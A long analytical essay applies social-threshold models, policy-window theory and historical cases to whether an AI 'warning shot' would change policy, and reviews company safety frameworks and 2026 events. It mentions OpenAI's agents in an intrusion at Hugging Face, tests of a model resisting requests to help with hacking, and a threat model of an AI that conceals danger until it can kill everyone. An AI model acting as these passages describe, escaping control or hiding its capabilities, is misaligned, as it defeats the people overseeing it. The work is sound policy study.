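Here are the answers to the five questions for each danger, with AI divided at the Hugging Face intrusion.

| Case | Was there a datable event? | Among whom did worry become acceptable? | Did people know that others agreed? | Did they agree on what to do? | How much had been done before? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes, 6 August 1945 | Press, public, scientists and officials | Probably | No | Some secrecy among physicists; proposals for control |
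| Recombinant DNA | Yes, the letter of July 1974 | Molecular biologists | Yes | Largely | One scientist's pause and a small meeting |
| Ozone | Not for shoppers; March 1988 for industry | Shoppers, then regulators, then industry | Yes | Yes, in steps | By 1988, national bans on sprays and two treaties |
| Climate change | Several, none with a lasting effect | Scientists and most Democrats | No, people guess too low | No | Decades of research |
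| COVID-19 in the United States | 11 March 2020, partway through a cascade | Most of the public, for some weeks | Yes | Briefly | Travel limits and pandemic drills |
| AI to mid-2026 | The statement of May 2023 comes closest | Researchers, laboratory heads, some politicians | Partly | No | A decade of safety research |
| AI after the intrusion | The letter of July and the essay of September 2026 | Company staff and executives | Yes, within the industry | On outside evaluators, not on limits | Company policies and testing institutes |

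### Who had a sharp moment

Worry became acceptable to most of a society almost at once in only two of these cases, the bombing of Hiroshima and the COVID-19 pandemic on 11 March 2020. By then the bomb had killed tens of thousands of people and the virus was filling hospitals. The other sudden shifts happened within a profession or an industry, some of them without any harm having occurred. Molecular biologists read the same journal, recognised the signatories of the 1974 letter and could see what they were giving up. The general public has no shared journal like this and no single group of people it trusts.

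Action did not depend on a sharp moment. Hiroshima was the clearest one, yet the governments that shared the alarm went on to build some 70,000 warheads. American shoppers and regulators had done much of their work to protect the ozone layer before anyone reported a hole in it. Governments also took up climate change without a single decisive event. *Global Warming and Artificial Intelligence*, a book chapter on world politics, credits a series of meetings and reports since the 1970s, and cites the political scientist Bentley Allan's view that scientists set the agenda while large uncertainties remained.

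Whether people agreed on a response is a better guide to what they did next. Biologists had a list of experiments to postpone, American regulators had decided in 1975 what they would do if the ozone theory held up, and South Korea had plans from earlier outbreaks. The governments of 1946 and the signatories of the 2023 statement on AI had no agreed next step. But agreement may matter less than these cases suggest, because people agree more easily when the sacrifice is small, as it was for biologists who lost a few months and shoppers who had to change deodorant.

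### One person in a hundred

A group can change its behaviour suddenly even when its members have hardly changed their minds. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave each person a threshold, the number of others they must see acting before they will act too. His main example is a riot, but he thought the idea would also apply to people sitting through a boring lecture and to bystanders in an emergency.

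If 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, the person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone. That is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join, those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins. Newspapers would describe a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

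The general rule is short. Let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share who are acting at step *t*. Then

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

and the cascade stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because nobody who is still waiting has seen enough people act.

In the second crowd, one person becoming slightly bolder would bring in all the others, without any dramatic cause. Something like this may have happened in September 2026. Amodei published his essay more than seven weeks after the intrusion, and his rivals agreed with him within days. In those days they had learned that a competitor would speak first, but little more about the danger itself.

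A dramatic event can also fail to make more people act. Suppose one person has a threshold of 0 and the other 99 have a threshold of 20, meaning each will act only after seeing 20 people do so. A frightening event then lowers the threshold of all 99 to two. Still only one person acts, because the others each need to see two. A pollster who asked these people in private would find them much readier to act, even though their public behavior hadn't changed.

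Outcomes are hard to predict because they depend on exactly who is present. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. When the spread is narrow, about six people at most end up rioting. When the standard deviation passes roughly 12.2, the number jumps to nearly 100, although the average threshold is still 25. In another calculation, he drew crowds of 100 at random from a city in which every threshold from 0 to 99 per cent is equally common. About half the time, nobody or only one person riots, because the crowd happens to include nobody who will start or nobody who will join the first rioter.

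People also give more weight to those they know. In one of Granovetter's examples, 48 of 100 people have joined, and a man with a threshold of 50 per cent has not. Fifteen of his 20 friends in the crowd have joined. If he counts each friend twice, he sees 63 out of 120, or 52.5 per cent, and joins. This would help explain why worry about AI could become normal among researchers while politicians still laughed at it.

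Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, found that outcomes may be less fragile than this. They let their simulated people make occasional mistakes, acting a little before their threshold was reached or failing to act after it, at an average error rate of 3 per cent. With 100 people at Granovetter's tipping point, only a quarter of cascades reached nearly everybody when nobody made mistakes. With mistakes, all of them did within about 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody acted early and restarted a stalled cascade. Groups of 1,000 needed about ten rounds, while groups of ten remained unpredictable.

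That is encouraging for Grace, who expects a few brave people to start the process. But it holds only where people are fairly willing to begin with, and a round in a simulation doesn't correspond to any number of days. The public is a large group, whereas the companies that build the most capable AI systems are closer to a group of ten. The calculations also use imaginary people, and nobody has measured the thresholds of real biologists, shoppers or heads of AI companies.

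### What a public event adds to private evidence

Granovetter takes thresholds as given. *Sparks and prairie fires*, by the economist Timur Kuran (1989), explains where they might come from and why they are hard to see. In his model of revolutions, people weigh the rewards and punishments for what they say in public against the discomfort of pretending. While the opposition looks weak, many people who dislike the government pretend to support it. Kuran calls this preference falsification. Each person's pretence makes the government look stronger to everyone else.

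This is why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure. The following spring Ayatollah Khomeini, who later replaced him, privately told associates that the Shah would survive.

Kuran separates what people privately want from what they expect others to support. In one of his examples, everybody publicly backs the government and continues to as long as they expect the opposition to have less than 20 per cent support. If they come to expect more, the boldest switch sides, then the next boldest, until everyone backs the opposition. In another example, too few people want a revolution for any announcement about other people's opinions to start one. Growing private discontent can make a revolution possible but cannot start it, because a discontented person who sees nobody else protesting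 still has good reason to keep quiet.

Evidence about a danger mostly changes private opinion. A public event can also change what people expect of one another, even if it contains no new evidence. The 2023 statement on extinction was meant to do this. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter anonymously behaved as Kuran would expect of people whose private views had changed more than they thought it safe to show.

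His account fits some of the other cases badly. The doctors who told Americans in early 2020 to worry about flu were not hiding any fear of the coronavirus. The experiment that corrected people's beliefs about their compatriots' views on climate change hardly changed what they were willing to do, so they may not have been hiding a wish to do more. It is harder to show that hidden opinions exist before a surprise than to use them to explain it afterward.

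### How often shocks change policy

Political scientists have studied the aftermath of disasters for decades, but they have mostly not asked whether people felt embarrassed. In *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, Birkland (1998) studied natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. The events could also mobilize interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it. Hobbhahn and Wolf in effect did the same when one called the intrusion a loss of control and the other called it a security problem.

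An issue can get onto the agenda without changing policy. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 10,976 natural hazard events in 85 countries over eight years with changes in those countries' policies for reducing disaster risk. Policies did not improve more in countries that had more disasters, or in countries where disasters killed more people, affected more people or cost more money. Nohrstedt says in Uppsala University's *Natural hazard events and national risk reduction measures unconnected* (2021) that a country's level of development and the type of disaster made no difference either.

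An average over thousands of floods and storms can hide a few that mattered a lot, and some reforms may take longer than eight years. Floods and storms are also familiar dangers that nobody is embarrassed to take seriously. Even so, the result gives less reason to hope that a bad enough AI accident would by itself produce good policy.

Some shocks do lead to laws. AI Impacts lists the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989, after which Congress required tankers to have double hulls, and the 1972 exposure of the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated for decades. Two years after that exposure, Congress passed a law on research with human subjects. By contrast, although COVID-19 had killed millions, the suspicion that it had escaped from a laboratory had led, as of 2023, to some efforts to ban risky virus research but no significant change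 of policy.

The political scientist John Kingdon offered an explanation for this unevenness, based on interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy. As the newsletter The Option Space summarises it, a policy changes when people recognise a problem, experts have a workable solution and the politics are favourable at the same time. Kingdon called this period a policy window, and because it closes again, someone has to have a proposal ready. A focusing event only helps people recognise the problem. An oil spill also suggests a solution, stronger hulls, but the virus's disputed origin left legislators without an agreed problem or solution.

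ChatGPT's release opened such a window. Governments used the window to found AI safety institutes, and the European Union used it to amend its draft AI Act. In September 2024 the United States, Britain, the European Union and others signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI. The treaty covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but does not limit how capable AI systems may become.

### Five conditions for an international agreement

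The Option Space proposes five conditions for a warning shot to lead to an agreement between countries, based on Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19. Its main example of success is Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986 and spread radioactive fallout across Europe, and within five months governments had adopted two binding conventions through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Here are the conditions applied to Chernobyl and to some of the cases above.

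| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | Hiroshima, 1945 | Ozone, 1985–87 | COVID-19, 2020 | Hugging Face, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An established institution | The IAEA | The United Nations, still being set up | The UN Environment Programme | The WHO | None for AI |
| A clear cause | Yes | Yes | Not until after the treaty | The virus, but its origin is disputed | OpenAI's agents, but the reason is disputed |
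| Harm across borders | Yes | No | Expected | Yes | Very little |
| Aligned political interests | Yes | No | Largely, by 1987 | In part | No |
| A solution ready | Yes | Proposals, none acceptable to both sides | In part | In part | In part |
| Result | Two conventions in five months | No agreement | A binding treaty | A treaty in 2025, without the United States | Steps towards an American-Chinese channel for incidents |

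The institution seems to matter most for speed. The Soviet Union, which had caused the accident and at first concealed it, already belonged to the IAEA, and the agency had nuclear experts and people who could draft a treaty. The Option Space notes that even the treaty banning landmines, a model of fast diplomacy, took 14 months. AI had no agency like the IAEA in July 2026.

Having an institution is not enough, however. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same official severity rating as Chernobyl, and the same agency dealt with both, but Fukushima led only to a non-binding plan. The pandemic treaty took more than three years to negotiate and gives nobody direct power to enforce it.

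Ozone does not fit the second condition. Scientists announced strong evidence of what was causing the hole two weeks after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, so a clear cause can help but is not necessary. The Option Space also states that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives to CFCs, but by 1987 the company only expected that a treaty would create a market for them.

Political alignment separates the successes from the failures better than anything else in the table, but the explanation is nearly circular, because we often learn that governments' interests were aligned by seeing them sign an agreement. Five conditions are also a lot to draw from four events, and The Option Space calls them a rough map rather than a predictive model. The agreements also differed in how much they demanded. The Chernobyl conventions obliged countries to warn one another about accidents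 and to help afterwards, but not to build fewer reactors, whereas the Baruch Plan would have required the United States to give up its bombs.

Later responses can build on earlier ones. After Three Mile Island, American utilities founded an institute that inspected their plants and compared their performance. The accident produced no treaty, but after Chernobyl the world's nuclear operators copied the institute. The Cuban missile crisis led first to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial test ban, and later to wider agreements in 1968 and 1972. An AI incident that seems to change little may still lead to a procedure that people need later.

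### Missing cases and the trouble with hindsight

Grace chose dangers that people had come to worry about, and so did The Option Space, which selected well-documented events that people often mention in discussions of AI. A list made this way leaves out dangers that people ignored for a long time. Leaded petrol would have been a fair addition. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned in 1925 that it would slowly poison the public, after several workers who made the additive had died. Manufacturers suspended sales but resumed them the next year, and sold leaded petrol to American drivers for half a century before the government began to phase it out. A few cases like this would make Grace's claim that societies usually respond without an alarm look weaker.

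Hindsight distorts the cases that remain. Kuran argues that historians overrate how predictable a revolution was, because its success makes some facts stand out and others fade. They also look for a cause as large as the effect, so they overlook small accidents. Psychologists have found that training people to resist this bias reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. Participants also distort the record by dating their first doubts too early.

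AI Impacts lists the Vienna Convention among the results of discovering the ozone hole, the same mistake Rowland's colleagues made in their memoir of him.

Kuran praises Alexis de Tocqueville for relying almost entirely on documents from before 1789 in his book on the French Revolution. By that standard COVID-19 is the best case here, because pollsters and phone companies recorded it week by week. The evidence about who felt afraid to speak is the weakest, because most of it comes from people like Szilard and Cohen describing their own side of a quarrel years later. The AI cases have plenty of evidence that can be dated, but they have not ended, so nobody can yet tell whether the alarm of 2026 was early, late or false.

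### Swine flu, 1976

No case so far involves a whole government acting on a false alarm. Recombinant DNA comes closest, because the danger turned out to be tiny, but the precautions were cheap. The American swine flu campaign of 1976 cost much more.

In February 1976 a young soldier died of influenza at Fort Dix, New Jersey. Tests showed that he had a swine flu virus that had infected some 200 others on the base. It seemed related to the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. David Sencer, the director of the CDC, recommended vaccinating the whole country, arguing that the government could tolerate wasted spending better than avoidable deaths. On 24 March President Ford announced the plan with the country's two most famous vaccine scientists, Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin, at his side. Congress soon voted $135 million for it.

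This was an almost perfect fire alarm moment for American officials. It had a date and eminent supporters, and everybody heard the same announcement, with a clear instruction, while there was still time to act. No epidemic followed. Sabin came to favour storing the vaccine until the virus reappeared, but the government went ahead. When insurers refused to cover the manufacturers, Congress took on the liability in August, days after an unexplained outbreak of pneumonia in Philadelphia had briefly looked like swine flu. Vaccination began in October and stopped in December, after more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, because it appeared to cause a rare paralysing illness, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in about one recipient in 100,000. Sencer lost his job two months later.

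Ford and Sencer may have been right to prepare, since even a small chance of another pandemic like that of 1918 could justify making a vaccine. Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg, who reviewed the affair for the government in 1978, criticised officials for tying the decision to make the vaccine to the decision to use it, and for not setting a point at which to reconsider. The biologists of 1974 had done better, because their pause was due to end with a meeting and their rules could be loosened as evidence came in.

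The affair also reverses the pressure Yudkowsky describes. Once Sencer had put his warning in writing, no politician wanted to be the one who had ignored it, so officials had more reason to fear looking careless than looking frightened. An event that makes worry acceptable can also make it socially risky to express doubt, whether or not the danger is real.

### How well each account fits

Yudkowsky is right that people suffer for giving early warnings, as Szilard, Rowland and several climate scientists did. He is also right that whole societies tend to agree on a danger only after it has done visible harm. But he is wrong to infer from disputed evidence that worry will always be embarrassing. While the evidence was still thin, biologists in 1974 and American officials in 1976 reached common knowledge that action was due. They could do so because people they trusted asked for something specific.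 His argument does not show that AI researchers or governments could never do the same, although so far they have not.

Grace describes the spread of concern better. In most of the cases, it passed from a few people to many through a series of small public steps, and much useful work on recombinant DNA and ozone came before any proof of harm. She underrates how suddenly concern can rise within a profession, as it did with the 1974 letter on recombinant DNA. Her account is least reassuring when the danger moves quickly. People had years to argue about ozone depletion, but COVID-19 was already spreading fast while Americans adjusted their opinions.

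Both focus on whether people dare to look afraid, and give less attention than the record warrants to rivalry between those who could act. For example, Truman and Stalin were rivals who both understood what an atomic bomb could do. In 2026 the heads of competing AI companies said openly that development should slow, but each still had to consider what the others would do if his company slowed first.

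## What follows for people who warn about AI

People who worry about AI have to decide what to do before they know whether an alarm will come. They can act on the evidence they already have, make it easier for others to speak up, prepare for the next accident, or persuade companies and governments to agree beforehand on a signal that would make them stop. One person can do all of these, but each takes time and credibility, and some of the arguments for them conflict.

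### Acting now and expecting no alarm

Yudkowsky recommends acting on present evidence because people who decide to wait tend to keep waiting. When MIRI was young and short of money, he noticed that people who had donated one year were likely to donate again the next, while people who planned to donate "next year" often had the same plan a year later. He began telling students who meant to give once they were richer to give about $5 every three months in the meantime, to a different organisation each time, so that they got used to deciding instead of postponing. He similarly advises researchers who want to leave AI safety until later to spend a couple of hours every six months working out their best plan for making AGI safe, and to publish it even if it is not good enough.

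He thinks waiting for a shock is especially unwise because of what he calls the law of continued failure. He imagines a country where only a nine-digit number protects each person's bank accounts and credit applications, and thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers. The theft would not lead to sensible reform, because a country capable of that would not have relied on such passwords in the first place. By the same reasoning, institutions that ignored earlier signs of danger will mishandle the next one.

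Yudkowsky makes an exception for institutions that already do almost everything right. He and Soares give NASA as an example in *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on their book's website. After a fire killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in 1967, engineers traced the probable cause to worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, and six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot learn from accidents this way because nobody can explain in comparable detail why a model misbehaved.

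Yudkowsky's claim that a shock helps only institutions that are already nearly competent is too strict as a law. South Korea's government handled the start of the 2015 MERS outbreak badly, refusing to name the hospitals where the virus was spreading, yet it was among the best prepared for COVID-19 in 2020. Yudkowsky could answer that South Korea must have been nearly competent already in 2015, but then nobody could tell which institutions the law covers until they had responded. The claim is more useful as a warning that a shock does not give an institution the skills or plans it lacks.

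Grace objects that the lack of an alarm is not evidence of how large a danger is. She imagines a society in which most people think the world is flat and nobody wants to seem odd by disagreeing. No single event will make everyone accept that it is round, but that is no reason to believe it is round merely because it might be. She argues that people should look at the evidence and allow for the social pressure on their judgment.

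Her objection applies to people who think the danger from AI is small. Yudkowsky is mainly addressing people who already think AGI has, say, an even chance of arriving within some number of years, but who still feel they should wait until things are clearer. If things will never become clearer in the way they hope, they have lost their reason for waiting.

### Making it easier for others to speak

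Grace suggests that people can ask themselves, without waiting for any event, whether they would be embarrassed to express deep concern about AI to the people around them. If so, they are probably less worried than the evidence warrants and should adjust.

She also suggests ways to help others say what they think. Somebody has to speak first, and she guesses that going from nobody to one person often matters most. That person doesn't have to make a dramatic announcement. Being steadily a little more worried in public than everyone else also helps. She recommends responding with curiosity instead of laughter to worries that sound wrong.

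Meetings can also be smaller. Grace imagines splitting an auditorium of 500 people who hear an alarm into a hundred rooms of five. If one person in ten were willing to leave first, about 41 of the rooms would contain at least one such person, who would have only four others to face. If people in the other rooms could see them leaving, some would follow. The organiser of a large meeting can get a similar effect by having people discuss a question in pairs, then in small groups, and then in front of everyone.

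Another of her remedies is to give people a reason to be careful other than fear. The host of a crowded party during the pandemic could put the drinks outside, so that guests uneasy about infection would have another reason to go out. The lawyers at Asilomar gave biologists a similar reason for caution when they told them that an accident could close their laboratories. An insurer that refused to cover a risky AI system would give its developer one too.

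Grace herself raises the main objection, that making worry easier to express could produce more false alarms. Embarrassment may be useful because it restrains people who panic easily, and many people already worry loudly on little evidence. However, most of her remedies help people say what they think, whether or not they are worried. Cohen felt that nobody at Asilomar could safely argue against precautions, and discussion in pairs would have helped him as much as it helps someone who is afraid.

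A more serious limitation is that competition now holds back the heads of AI companies more than embarrassment does. Grace's remedies are likely to help more with their employees, since nearly a quarter of the first people to sign the July 2026 letter withheld their names.

### Preparing for the next warning shot

Governments find it hard to regulate a technical danger that is still abstract. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the EA Forum, argues that an incident makes this much easier, because legislators can "respond to demonstrated failures" instead of acting on a possible future scenario. Pauses and compulsory oversight, which look politically impossible today, might then be open for discussion.

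Policy windows close quickly, and advocates need contacts as well as a finished proposal. *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, an essay on how advocates should communicate in a crisis, notes that the organisations with the most influence over new laws also know the people who need to hear their proposals. Preparing therefore means drafting a law, agreeing on how to explain what an accident shows, and finding people who can brief ministers within days.

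Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an accident will make the danger clear. They argue that an AI system capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first, so any disaster that people survive will probably involve a weaker system. People may then draw the wrong lesson. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, AI companies could say that they should be allowed to move faster to build an AI that defends against pandemics.

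A shock can also lead to bad policy. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some American officials already wanted to. Yudkowsky and Soares use this example to show that people who are prepared can turn even a loosely related event into drastic action, perhaps including a ban on superintelligence. The same example shows that a shock helps people who have a plan, even if the plan is bad.

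The accident might even be too severe to help. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* describes a scenario in which someone starts a pandemic with the help of AI. Governments might be so busy coping with it that they could do little else, while companies kept developing AI at nearly the same speed.

Preparation reduces the risk that an accident will lead to wrong lessons and bad laws. People are less likely to misread an accident if someone has already explained what it would mean. A law that critics have had months to examine is likely to be better than one written in a week, and it can include a review date, which the planners of the 1976 swine flu campaign failed to set. But preparation won't help if the first clear accident comes too late.

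*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, another EA Forum post, warns against relying on an accident to persuade people. It argues that those who respond will be the people campaigners have already won over through petitions, volunteering and long, tedious conversations. The White House accord of September 2026 fits this view. It included outside evaluators, which company heads had endorsed two weeks earlier, but no limits on the speed of AI development, for which the company heads had no agreed plan. President Trump's opposition to slowing down explains the lack of limits at least as well as the lack of a plan does.

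### Building an alarm in advance

Grace suggests that anyone who thinks AI needs a fire alarm should build one, as people did for fires. They should choose measurable benchmarks ahead of time, get people with authority to agree on what the benchmarks mean and which precautions should follow, and publish how close AI systems are to each benchmark. A company could give someone a job like a fire warden's, with the power to order colleagues to stop working on a project. People can write the rules for this calmly, as they do evacuation rules, before anyone's project is at stake.

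Developers usually write such rules as if-then commitments. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must hold it back until certain safeguards are in place. For example, a company might promise not to release a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon until it can reliably block such requests and prevent the model from being stolen. To keep this promise, the company needs a test for the ability, a threshold at which the rule applies, and someone who can enforce the response. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set such thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them.

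The obvious weakness is that a company can change its own rule when obeying it starts to hurt its business. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this, in different ways.

### Anthropic drops its pledge

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy set out levels of capability and the safeguards each would need, and committed the company to pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to stop training stronger systems "if our AI scaling outstrips our ability to comply" with its own safety rules.

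The policy had some effect. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, without first having to prove it was dangerous, because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. But eight days before the release, Anthropic had narrowed its security standard. The standard no longer required it to protect the model from theft by sophisticated insiders.

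On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the old rule as a binary trigger and the new ones as more flexible. One executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaces the trigger with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports, outside reviews and an appendix on what the company will do about competitors. Anthropic (2026) said these measures would make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

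That may be true, since outsiders can learn a lot from a published risk report. But they no longer know in advance what finding would make Anthropic stop, and a fire alarm depends on that knowledge. By 8 July Anthropic had revised the policy four more times. Frequent revision is sensible for a company that is still learning, but outsiders will find it hard to remember what the signal means.

Anthropic never had to carry out the pause it had promised, but it did pause some of its riskier training in August 2026, six months after dropping the pledge. Something other than an advance promise can therefore make a company pause, and in this case an embarrassing series of break-ins seems to have been more effective than the pledge.

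### OpenAI reaches its highest level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated the danger from a model as low, medium, high or critical. If a model was still rated critical after OpenAI added safeguards, the company would not develop it further. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the later version, sums up the top rating as "do not train further".

In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this with its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has only two levels. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. The definition of Critical for hacking stayed almost the same. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry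 out a new kind of attack on such systems given only a general goal. But OpenAI changed the response it had promised, more than a year before any of its models reached that level.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the Critical level. Without waiting for proof, it paused work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules and began monitoring the model whenever it used tools. These precautions were more than symbolic, since OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The threshold only partly explains that summer's pause in training, however, because OpenAI also linked the pause to the Hugging Face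 intrusion.

By 1 September OpenAI was convinced that Astra had reached the level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes expert tests in which the model found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took effect when the browser opened a file. It then ran commands on the computer itself. OpenAI also reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of test requests meant to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, and that further safeguards would catch some of the rest.

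OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls it the most capable model the company had broadly deployed, though at first only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work, some of it unrelated to security.

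This was a working alarm for OpenAI's staff. A rule required them to take precautions while the evidence was still uncertain, and the company took costly ones within days. But the alarm called for more safeguards, not a halt, and no government or rival had agreed to respond to it. OpenAI also wrote the rule, interpreted the tests and decided that the safeguards were good enough. Releasing the model may have been right, since people who defend computer systems can use its abilities too, but outsiders had little to go on except the company's account.

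OpenAI is again rewriting its safety framework, now that its models are reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023 (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). The old framework may well be out of date, but a company that revises its thresholds as it reaches them is in a poor position to judge whether it is being careful enough.

### Thresholds in law

Legislators could solve this problem by taking away the companies' power to set the thresholds. So far they have only partly done so. GovAI notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

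The European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents. California's threshold is ten times higher. Developers above it with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework. The state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation.

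These thresholds are easy to check, but they measure the size of a training run rather than what the model can do. A developer that crosses one has to write reports and take precautions, but neither law names an ability at which the developer must stop. California can fine a company for breaking its own published framework, which gives voluntary promises some legal force. The threat of a fine also gives companies a reason to promise less, and a $1 million fine is small for a company with revenue in the billions.

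### When waiting is cheaper

Whether it makes sense to act on weak evidence depends on four numbers. Let *p* be the chance that the danger is real, *C* the cost of acting, *L* the loss if the danger is real and nobody acts in time, and *q* the chance that a clear signal of a real danger arrives early enough to act on.

Someone who acts now pays *C* whatever happens. Someone who waits pays nothing if the danger turns out not to be real. If it is real, they pay *C* after a timely signal, or lose *L* without one. The expected cost of waiting is therefore

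*p* × [*q* × *C* + (1 − *q*) × *L*]

In an invented example, the danger has a 5 per cent chance of being real, acting costs $1 billion, and a late response means a loss of $100 billion.

| Chance of a clear signal in time | Expected cost of waiting | Cost of acting now |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.0 billion | $1 billion |
| 50% | $2.5 billion | $1 billion |
| 81% | $1.0 billion | $1 billion |
| 90% | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |

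Waiting is cheaper only if the chance of a timely signal is above about 81 per cent. If the possible loss is $1,000 billion, the chance has to be above 98 per cent. With stakes this high, two people can agree that the danger is unlikely and still disagree about what to do, because only one of them expects a timely signal.

The same formula supports Grace's objection. If the danger has only a 0.5 per cent chance of being real, waiting costs an expected $0.5 billion, less than the cost of acting, even when there is no chance of a signal. The lack of an alarm matters only to people who already think *p* × *L* is larger than *C*.

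The example overstates the case for early action because it assumes that acting early always works. If it prevented the loss only half the time, but people could still respond to a later signal, the break-even chance would fall from 81 to about 61 per cent. It would fall to about the same figure if early action always worked but cost twice as much.

Nobody knows the value of *q* for AI, and we can't estimate it from the historical cases because they are not a fair sample of dangers. But people can change it by preparing in advance. If a government needs two years to pass a law, a signal that comes six months before a disaster is useless to it. The same signal would be in time if the government had a law ready, or if a company were already required to stop at a threshold.

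### What false alarms cost

The calculation leaves out the Lemoine effect, the chance that a false alarm will make people ignore the next warning. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* gives examples of the effect but doesn't measure it. Weather forecasting provides better evidence, because forecasters issue thousands of warnings and record what happens. In the United States, about three in four tornado warnings are false alarms.

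The economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter studied American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). They found that tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. After adjusting for other differences between the tornadoes and the places hit, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more deaths.

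In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto found no such effect in a survey of more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States. A county's actual false alarm rate did not predict whether residents said they would take shelter, and residents had little idea what the rate was. People may not do what they told a survey they would do when a siren sounds, so the deaths are the more worrying evidence, though Simmons and Sutter could not observe why people died.

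An experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), reported in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, helps to explain the difference. People decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, using advice from a computer that gave some groups more false alarms than others. Very high rates of false alarms led to worse decisions, but a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. People followed the advice more often, and decided better, when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

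One mistaken warning about AI is therefore unlikely to ruin the credibility of everyone who gives such warnings, but a long series of them might. The comparison with the weather is limited because a tornado warning usually expires within an hour, and then everyone can see whether it was right. A warning that AI may cause a catastrophe often has no date, so events cannot refute it, and listeners judge the speaker's motives instead.

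People who warn about AI can give a probability and a date, as forecasters do. Even then, someone who gives a 5 per cent chance of disaster within ten years will probably seem to have been wrong if no disaster happens, even though they had said that was the most likely outcome. They can protect themselves a little by also making predictions that people can check sooner, such as how well AI systems will do on a particular hacking test next year.
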